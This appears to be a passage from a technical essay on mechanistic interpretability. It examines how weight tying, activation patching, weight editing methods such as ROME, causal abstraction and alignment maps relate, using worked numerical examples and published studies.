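Lopardo and colleagues conclude that tying biases the embedding matrix towards its output role and that this makes the early layers less effective. In each of their three pairs of released models, the two models differ in more than tying. The table shows the share of each token's ten nearest neighbours in the tied matrix that are also among its ten nearest in each untied matrix.

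| Tied and untied models | Shared with untied output | Shared with untied input | Early mismatch, tied and untied | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B and OLMo-1B-0724 | 73.3% | 49.6% | 9.2 and 7.0 bits | Version of the training data |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B | 40.8% | 37.2% | 17 and 7 bits | Architectural details and vocabulary |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | 71.0% | 36.6% | 25 and 12 bits | Size, and possibly training data |

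These differences matter less for the similarity results than for the early-layer result. Both untied matrices in a pair come from the same model, so different training data should reduce both similarities and can't easily explain why one is higher. However, untied input vectors keep more of their random starting values, which could explain the gap by making them match any other matrix poorly, including the input matrix of a second untied model. Lopardo and colleagues do not report that comparison. The early-layer result comes from comparing the tied model directly with the untied one, so any difference between them could contribute to it.

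Press and Wolf had already made a cleaner comparison in the LSTM, an older kind of language model, by training tied and untied versions on the same data. They ranked the distances between pairs of words in each matrix and correlated the rankings. The tied matrix's correlation with the untied output matrix was 0.65 in a small model and 0.77 in a large one, compared with 0.31 and 0.45 for the untied input matrix. This supports the claim that a tied matrix resembles an output matrix more than an input matrix, although transformers might behave differently.

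The gradient experiment removes the differences in data and size. Lopardo and colleagues trained two tied OLMo-1B models for 10,000 steps and multiplied the input role's gradients by five in one of them. In that model, the shared table was more similar to the untied input matrix (0.222 versus 0.216) and less similar to the untied output matrix (0.369 versus 0.384). Both changes are in the predicted direction, which is evidence that the balance of gradients affects the table. But the gap between the two similarities shrank by only an eighth, and with one run per setting it is unclear how much would have changed by chance.

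If the input role normally supplies 30 percent of the gradient norm and the output role 70 percent, multiplying the input gradient by five would make it about twice as large as the output gradient. The table still resembled the output matrix more, so gradient size is only part of the explanation unless the shares changed greatly later in training.

The experiment did not test whether rebalancing the gradients repairs the early layers. Benchmark results were mixed, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose slightly from 35.71 to 36.64. In controlled comparisons at small scale, tying also does little or no overall harm. In *Leviathan* (2026), a tied model reached a slightly lower loss than an untied one (2.784 versus 2.801), although the untied model had 50 percent more parameters. The evidence that the output role shapes a tied table is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence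 that this makes the model worse.

Some properties of embeddings have causes other than weight tying. *Kronecker Embeddings* found that the nearest neighbours of a word such as "run" are mostly variants like "Run" in both tied and untied models. *Representational Capacity* (2026) found that nearly all the models whose token vectors overlap strongly are tied, but it also found untied models with strong overlap and tied models without it.

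### Training as a common cause

Patching the vector for "Rome" at one position shows what the vector contributes in a particular run, but not why it has its value. Training, which set that value, is a common cause of what the table does at the input and at the output.

A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose that the first use of w would work best at 0.5 and the second at 2.5, and that errors in the second matter three times as much. Training then minimises

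L(w) = (w − 0.5)² + 3·(w − 2.5)²

The minimum is at w = 2, the value in the running example. If the two weights had been separate from the start, training would have produced w_A = 0.5 and w_B = 2.5. Multiplying the first use's gradient by five, as in the OLMo experiment, moves the shared minimum to 1.25.

A equals 2 when x1 = 1 partly because of what the weight's second use required during training. However, patching B in a forward pass would leave A unchanged. Both statements are correct because the first concerns a change to what training rewards, while the second concerns a change to an activation after training.

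For the same reason, patching cannot show that w = 2 is a compromise. Setting A to zero lowers Y by 14 whether training led to that value because of A, B or both.

### From a patching site to a weight edit

Model editing often starts with a result about single runs and uses it to choose a permanent change. Its usual aim is to replace a fact, for example to make a model say that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami instead of Barcelona. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, describe the common approach, called locate-then-edit:

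1. Add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Lionel Messi", so that the model no longer gives the right answer.
2. Use denoising to find where clean activations recover the answer, a procedure called causal tracing. The main early site is usually a feed-forward block in the early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject.
3. Record the vector k that enters the block's second matrix W at that token. Find an output v* that would make the model give the new answer.
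4. Change W to W + Δ, so that (W + Δ)k ≈ v*.

Steps 2 and 3 concern the use of W at one token, but the model applies the new matrix at every position of every later prompt. The consequences are easy to derive for the simplest update that satisfies step 4:

Δ = (v* − Wk)·kᵀ / (k·k)

If another token sends the vector q into the same matrix, its output changes by

Δq = (v* − Wk)·(k·q) / (k·k)

The other token receives 60 percent of the intended change when k = (1, 0) and q = (0.6, 0.8). It receives none only if q is orthogonal to k. A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually orthogonal directions, and a model uses the matrix in far more contexts than that.

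Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, apply the same algebra to attention heads. They point out that such an update amounts to adding a fixed vector to the activations, scaled by an amount that depends on the input. In causal terms, one weight edit is a set of activation edits, one for each use of the weight.

Editing methods are designed to limit unintended effects. ROME, a widely used method that Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, adjusts its update using statistics from a large collection of text. A later method, AlphaEdit, restricts the weight change to directions that should leave a chosen set of other facts unchanged.

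### Whether localization predicts successful edits

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact and layer, they measured how much of the correct answer's probability tracing restored. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at that layer and measured how far its probability rose towards 1.

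The correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

ROME reached an average score of 99 percent at layer 6 and more than 96 percent at every other tested layer except the last, which may have left little for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests the choice of layer explained only 58.5 percent of the variance on average, which left far more room for tracing to help, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The largest gain came from a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to produce the right answer despite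 noise on the subject.

Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing finds where information about a fact passes through the network, while editing success shows where a change can override that information. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, an edit in one layer may override what several others contribute. This could happen even if the model used each matrix only once, so weight sharing isn't needed to explain the result.

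Wang and Veitch's experiment supports this interpretation. Earlier work had used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B as the place where the model represents truthfulness. A simple intervention worked much better on these heads than on random ones. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random sets often did just as well. For five of 24 randomly chosen heads, editing that head alone matched the effect of training the output matrices of all the heads. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour is located where the edit was made.

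On average, tracing partly predicts which edits work best. Park and Jo edited 500 facts at a time in models that generate text by filling in masked words. Edits worked best when they used the vector k from the last subject token, as tracing suggested. The best layers overlapped with the traced ones but did not match exactly, so they chose layers by testing edits directly. The choice of token determines which k the edit uses, but the edited matrix still applies at every token.

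It may be more useful to know where in the weights information is actually stored. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted personal details of invented people in two OLMo models. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's data update only its own randomly chosen 5 percent of the eligible weights. They then tested methods for removing the details of three groups.

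The precision score is the probability that a random weight from the correct set changed more, or in a more relevant way, than a random weight outside it. Chance is 0.5. In the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515 for email addresses, even though it suppressed the answers well. A simple method given the correct weights scored 0.915. It also leaked the fewest email addresses after further training on other people's details, but it protected phone and licence numbers no better than the best existing method.

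These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, because Boglioni and colleagues knew the locations in advance rather than inferring them from activations. The planted details were also scattered over individual weights throughout most of the network, so no single activation node corresponds to a detail's location. Facts that a model learns in ordinary training may be spread even more widely.

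*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used records of people correcting AI agents to find where failures arise inside the model. None of the low-compute measurements it tested could predict, before training, whether a localized edit would work better than training the model to imitate the corrections.

### Side effects

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edits with negated sentences, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English". Changing "is" to "is not" made little difference, and the edited models seemed to have learned a link between "Darrieux" and "English".

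Edits based on the last subject token are likely to fail this way because, in an ordinary language model, the state at "Darrieux" cannot depend on later words. The vector k is therefore identical in both sentences, and the edited matrix adds the same change to both. Later layers could still take "not" into account, but the edit does nothing to make that happen.

Damage can also accumulate. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) reviews evidence that repeated edits can undo earlier ones, disrupt wider knowledge and weaken safety behaviour. The extent of the damage depends partly on how the model stores information. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model, keeping the data and the three removal methods the same. With every method, models that kept different kinds of knowledge more separate lost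 less of what they were supposed to retain.

### Changing one use alone

A researcher has to untie a shared weight before changing only one of its uses. For an edited fact, they would store both W and W + Δ and apply the edited matrix only at the last token of the subject. If the new answer still appears, the edit works through that use. Any side effects that disappear must have depended on the other uses. The problem with "is not" would remain, because it arises at the use that the edit targets.

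Whoever edits the matrix also has to specify where the edited version applies on a new prompt. Some editing systems do this with a separate component that switches between the edited and original model. This avoids some unintended uses of the edit, but the model no longer has a single shared weight.

With tied embeddings, a researcher can likewise copy the table, then change the row for "Rome" at the input and leave the output row as it was. This measures what the input role contributes, given the values that joint training produced. To find out what an input table would have learned on its own, the researcher has to untie the weights before training. In the earlier calculation, untying after training leaves both weights at 2, while untying before training gives 0.5 and 2.5.

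Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) separated the two roles in this second way in *Onóna*. They added a second embedding table that can be used at the input, the output or both. Removing either table from a trained model always made it worse, but they note that removal changes both roles together, so it can't show what each role contributes. They therefore trained four models with 142 million parameters from scratch, using the same data order and starting weights wherever the designs allowed.

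| Where the model uses the second table | Change in loss |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 |
| Input only | −0.0073 |
| Output only | +0.0072 |
| Input and output | −0.0200 |

The effects of the two separate changes almost cancel, so nearly all of the joint improvement comes from an interaction between the roles. Luo and colleagues trained each version only once. In a related test, two runs of the standard model with different random seeds differed by 0.0084, which is more than either separate effect. The joint improvement is larger than this difference, but the signs of the separate effects could be due to chance.

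## Causal abstraction when weights are shared

Patches and weight edits measure how much a component matters. Researchers use causal abstraction to test a more ambitious claim, that a network carries out a particular algorithm. Some algorithms apply the same rule in two steps. If a network passes the test for such an algorithm, that does not by itself show that the network uses one mechanism for both steps.

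### Matching an algorithm to a network

The algorithm and the network are both causal models, one high-level and one low-level. Geiger and colleagues connect them with an alignment, which has two parts. The first assigns a group of activations to each high-level variable. Groups cannot overlap, and some activations may belong to none. The second is a function for each high-level variable that converts the activations in its group into a value of that variable. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if the following holds for every matched pair of interventions:

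translation of (network after its intervention) = algorithm after the matching intervention

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a circuit that has four inputs, i1 to i4, each 0 or 1. Gate E1 returns 1 if i1 = i2 and 0 otherwise. Gate E2 does the same for i3 and i4, and the output C is 1 if E1 = E2. A small network implements the circuit. Its first layer computes

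h1 = max(0, i1 − i2), h2 = max(0, i2 − i1)

h3 = max(0, i3 − i4), h4 = max(0, i4 − i3)

With d1 = h1 + h2 and d2 = h3 + h4, the remaining layers compute

output = max(0, |d1 − d2| − 0.99·(d1 + d2))

The alignment assigns h1 and h2 to E1, which is 1 when they are equal. It assigns h3 and h4 to E2 in the same way. C is 1 when the network's output is zero.

An interchange intervention, the operation behind activation patching, copies a value from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base. To test the alignment of E1, a researcher performs the same interchange on both models:

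1. Run both on the base input (1, 1, 1, 0). In the circuit, E1 = 1, E2 = 0 and C = 0. In the network, the first layer is (0, 0, 1, 0) and the output is 0.01, which also means C = 0.
2. Run both on the source input (1, 0, 0, 0). In the circuit, E1 = 0, E2 = 1 and C = 0. In the network, the first layer is (1, 0, 0, 0).
3. Insert the source value of E1 into the circuit's base run. Now E1 and E2 are both 0, so C = 1.
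4. Insert the source values of h1 and h2 into the network's base run. The first layer becomes (1, 0, 1, 0), so d1 and d2 are both 1 and the output is max(0, −1.98) = 0. This means C = 1, as the circuit predicts.

Both inputs originally gave C = 0, so the patch cannot have succeeded by copying the source's answer.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same final output. Geiger and colleagues built a similar network by hand to compare four shapes, each of three possible kinds, which gives 3⁴ = 81 inputs. Replacing one intermediate variable allows 81² = 6,561 combinations of base and source, and replacing both variables from separate sources allows 81³ = 531,441. The network matches the algorithm in every case.

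Trained networks rarely match an algorithm so neatly. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers. Up to layer 4, the tests could locate each number separately, and at layer 11 they could locate only the complete sum. Between those layers, algorithms that first add two of the numbers were only partly accurate. An algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the complete sum scored perfectly in every layer, but it doesn't specify the order of addition. A high score is therefore informative only if the algorithm is specific enough that the tests could have shown it to be wrong.

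Networks often spread one piece of information over many neurons. In such cases, researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts activations into new coordinates. They patch the activations in those coordinates, then apply the inverse to convert them back. In the running example, the coordinates could be the sum S = A + B and the difference D = A − B. Inputs of 1 and 3 give S = 8 and D = −4, while inputs of 5 and 1 give S = 12. Inserting the second sum into the first run and keeping the first run's difference gives A = 4 and B = 8, so Y = 4 + 8 + 32 = 44. Distributed alignment search, the usual method, trains the map so that the patched network gives the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

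### Equal functions and shared weights

All three gates in the circuit apply the same function. The network's first layer contains the same small block of weights twice, once for each pair of inputs. Untying weights never changes the result of an activation patch, so the network would pass the same tests whether it stored that block once or twice.

The two blocks don't even have to be equal. Suppose we double the weights that produce h1 and h2, so that d1 is 0 or 2 while d2 is still 0 or 1. The output is then 0.02 when only d1 is positive, 0.01 when only d2 is positive, and 0 otherwise. The circuit is still a correct abstraction, with the same function in both gates, although the weights behind them now differ by a factor of two. The final gate also applies that function, through different weights in later layers. Finding that two steps compute the same function is therefore not evidence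 that they share weights.

Whether an algorithm repeats a function depends on how one chooses its variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second version of the circuit that keeps E1 but replaces E2 with a variable K, which computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output then copies K. One can translate between the two versions without losing information, because E2 is 1 exactly when E1 = K. The first version uses one function three times, while the second uses three different functions.

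An abstraction can also hide repetition. Geiger and colleagues model bubble sort, which passes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Every pass follows the same rules, much as every loop of a looped transformer uses the same weights. Geiger and colleagues merge the variables for all the passes and then keep only the values on which the passes settle. The result is a correct abstraction that relates an unsorted list to a sorted one, but it contains no passes, so it can't show whether every pass follows the same rules.

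### Two algorithms for the running example

Two high-level models of the running example differ only in whether A and B share a mechanism.

Separate mechanisms: A = f(x1), B = g(x2)

Shared mechanism: A = f(x1), B = f(x2)

In both models, Y = A + B + A·B, and f and g initially double their input. In the first model, one can replace f without replacing g.

Both models get a perfect score on every activation test. For example, with base inputs of 1 and 3, taking A from a source run where x1 = 2 sets A to 4. Both models then predict Y = 4 + 6 + 24 = 34, which is what the network returns.

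The shared and separate models make different predictions when we edit the weight. If we change w from 2 to 1, then A = 1, B = 3 and Y = 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, as the shared model predicts. If we change only A's mechanism in the separate model, then A = 1 but B stays at 6, so the model predicts Y = 1 + 6 + 6 = 13.

| Change | Separate mechanisms | Shared mechanism | Network that stores w once |
|---|---|---|---|
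| Set A to 4 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Halve the multiplier for both A and B | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Halve the multiplier for A only | 13 | Not expressible | Requires untying |

The result of 7 refutes the claim that the edit changes only A's mechanism, but not the separate model as a whole, because replacing f and g together also gives 7. Whether the separate model passes depends on which interventions the comparison includes. Geiger and colleagues require every intervention in the chosen high-level set to match some intervention on the network. If that set includes replacing f alone, and the only network interventions are edits to w, the separate model fails because no value of w gives both A = 1 and B = 6. The model passes if the set includes only joint replacements.

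The untied copy poses the opposite problem. The shared model passes as an abstraction of it as long as the researcher always gives both weights the same value. But setting only the first weight to 1 produces 13, which the shared model cannot represent. The definition allows some low-level interventions to have no high-level counterpart, so a researcher could leave this one out and still call the shared model an abstraction. A convincing test for shared weights must therefore include an attempt to change one use of the weight without changing the other.

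### Changing two mechanisms together

Geiger and colleagues also allow interventionals, a more general kind of intervention that transforms existing equations instead of just replacing them. For example, an interventional can halve whatever A's equation returns, so its result depends on the old equation.

An interventional can transform several equations at once, and each new equation may depend on all the old ones. The framework can therefore express a joint change to A and B:

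A = f(x1), B = g(x2) → A = ½·f(x1), B = ½·g(x2)

Applied to the doubling functions, this gives A = 1, B = 3 and Y = 7. But the framework can also express halving f alone. It permits joint changes without requiring them, so it doesn't represent the fact that both equations depend on one stored number.

To exclude unruly transformations, Geiger and colleagues pick out sets of changes that behave like setting variables. Such a set obeys two rules:

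- Changes to different targets have the same result in either order.
- A second change to the same target cancels the first.

Halving the multiplier breaks the second rule, because halving it twice takes it from 2 to 0.5 instead of 1. Setting the multiplier to a chosen number satisfies the rule, since setting it to 1 and then to 3 leaves it at 3.

These rules make the difference between the two models precise. Setting both multipliers to 1 takes two independent changes if the mechanisms are separate, but a single indivisible change if the mechanism is shared. Both sets of changes satisfy the rules, so the choice between the models depends on how the network stores its weights.

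By the same rules, Geiger and colleagues count individual activations and attention heads as "separable components with distinct mechanisms". A and B qualify too, even though both depend on w, so distinct mechanisms in this sense can share weights.

Pîslar and colleagues point out that constructive abstraction itself does not cover interventionals. The simplest remedy is to use the network's weight model, in which w is a variable, and to make f a variable in the algorithm. Changing w to 1 then just sets a variable, so researchers can test it the same way they test a patch.

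### Inputs that always agree

A test can also fail to distinguish two components because of the inputs it uses. In the running example, if x1 = x2 = x on every test input, then A = B in every unpatched run. An algorithm with one intermediate variable, P = 2x, and the output Y = 2P + P² then describes the network, if P stands for A and B together. Setting P to its value on the source input x = 3 gives P = 6 and Y = 48, and patching both A and B to 6 also gives Y = 48.

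Interventions can still distinguish P from A alone. With a base input of 1, patching only A to 6 leaves B at 2 and gives Y = 6 + 2 + 12 = 20 instead of 48. Separate weights would not remove the ambiguity in ordinary runs, because with multipliers of 2 and 1, for example, A would always be twice B and one variable could still describe both.

Patching A and B does not reveal which input matters. Suppose the output ignores B, so Y = A, and the only test inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Suppose also that the algorithm is a chain, P → Q → R, with Q = 2P and R = Q, and that Q is aligned with A and R with Y, but P is aligned with x2, the wrong input. The algorithm still passes every test of its intermediate variable, Q. For example, on the input (1, 1), patching A to its value from the (0, 0) run changes Y to 0, and the corresponding change to Q changes R to 0.

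This abstraction attributes the output to x2, although x2 has no effect on it. On the input (1, 0), the algorithm predicts 0, but the network returns 2.

Adding the explicit condition that x1 = x2 would make the algorithm's predictions correct, but it would still identify the wrong cause. Every causal model needs assumptions about its inputs. For any limited set of tests, someone could construct a network that behaves identically on them and differently elsewhere. This is a good reason to report which inputs a test covered, but it does not excuse an error that a single unequal pair of inputs would expose. Researchers can run such a pair even if it never occurs in practice. The problem does not depend on shared weights, and it would remain if B had a separate weight of 5.

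### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

A more general problem comes from the freedom to choose the alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task will pass every interchange test on any network that satisfies five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
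- No layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Because the activations identify the input, a sufficiently flexible map can compute the output the algorithm would give after a patch. The map can then choose an activation vector that produces this output, since one exists for every output. The map therefore implements the algorithm itself, when it is meant to find the algorithm in the network.

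Sutter and colleagues first tried this on a small network that tests whether two pairs of vectors are both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, two of the three algorithms they considered were much less accurate in the third layer, which seemed to indicate where the network handled the relevant information. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in every layer. Even a network with random weights reached more than 80 percent accuracy. The third algorithm stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map, probably because the non-linear map was too small.

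They then tested indirect object identification in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps reached 100 percent accuracy on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map made the algorithm fit almost perfectly throughout training. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance more closely. The theorem does not cover the results for untrained models, because those models do not solve the task.

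The main defence of causal abstraction is that a good explanation should also work on new cases. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, and a map they trained had low accuracy on names that were not in its training data. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to explore which mappings to accept. This defence answers only part of the objection, because other non-linear maps did generalise to unseen test inputs.

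Another defence is to allow only linear maps. That prevents the theorem from applying, but it assumes that networks represent the relevant information linearly. There is growing evidence that networks represent some information nonlinearly, so the restriction could make researchers miss a real mechanism.

### Parasite features

Even a linear map can make a network appear to use a mechanism it does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a map can join two unrelated directions in activation space, one that separates the inputs by some property and one that changes the output. The first direction can then determine when a patch pushes along the second.

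Two activations are enough to show how this works. Let g be −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and suppose that nothing later in the network reads it. Let n determine the verb, which is singular when n is negative and plural when n is positive. All the test sentences have singular subjects, so n is always −1. Now take the alignment map

z1 = g, z2 = n − g

A sentence about a man has z1 = −1 and z2 = 0, while a sentence about a woman has z1 = 1 and z2 = −2. Copying z1 from the second sentence into the first gives z1 = 1 and z2 = 0. Converting back gives g = 1 and n = z2 + z1 = 1, so the verb becomes plural. The network does not use g, so the test wrongly suggests that gender controls the verb's number.

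A rotation, the standard kind of alignment map, is less flexible. In this example it could raise n by at most 1, to the boundary between singular and plural. It could cross the boundary if the values of g were further apart.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable invertible linear map exists if both directions exist, do not coincide and satisfy

gap / spread > (max + t) / (2·s)

Here t is the distance along the output direction beyond which the output is certain, and s is a distance from zero along the separating direction that every input exceeds on its own side. The gap is the smallest distance between an ordinary state and the threshold t on either side. The spread is the largest difference within one class along the separating direction, and max is the largest ordinary value along the output direction. Tight, well-separated classes therefore make parasite features easier to create.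 A similar result has been proved for rotations under stricter conditions.

They created the gender example in Pythia-1B, although no sensible grammar would make a verb's number depend on its subject's gender. They also studied a more plausible feature in Llama-3.1-8B, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the lack of one in 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone could not reliably produce this change, but adding a linear transformation of just two coordinates after the rotation could.

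Sutter and colleagues tested whether this was a real carry feature by moving the model's state to points throughout the two-dimensional space and recording the output. The direction that separated prompts with and without a carry was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, however, the two directions could align.

They also removed the two-dimensional space. Addition accuracy fell from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, compared with an average of 99.12 percent when they removed random two-dimensional spaces. Addition therefore barely depended on the space that appeared to carry the 1. Sutter and colleagues caution that other components may have compensated, and that the model could still represent the carry non-linearly.

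Researchers had already disagreed about similar cases. As *Parasite Features* recounts, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that a patch is misleading if it relies on a direction that later computation does not use. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can lie partly along such a direction. Sutter and colleagues accept that relying on an unused direction is not wrong in itself, but they object to joining two causally unrelated directions, whether or not the network uses either of them elsewhere.

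The charge of parasitism therefore depends on what counts as causally unrelated, which they define only informally. They consider two directions causally unrelated if the directions represent concepts that are unrelated in the training data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number, or if moving along one leaves the effect of the other unchanged. The first condition is enough to decide the gender example. It is less helpful for the carry, which is related to the correct answer, so the evidence there comes from the perpendicular directions and the ablation.

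Weight sharing does not cause the problem with unrestricted maps or parasite features. The equality network in the 2025 experiments uses each weight once per input, and the example with g and n needs no shared weights. Untying the weights of Pythia or Llama would not help, because patches made through an alignment map change only activations.
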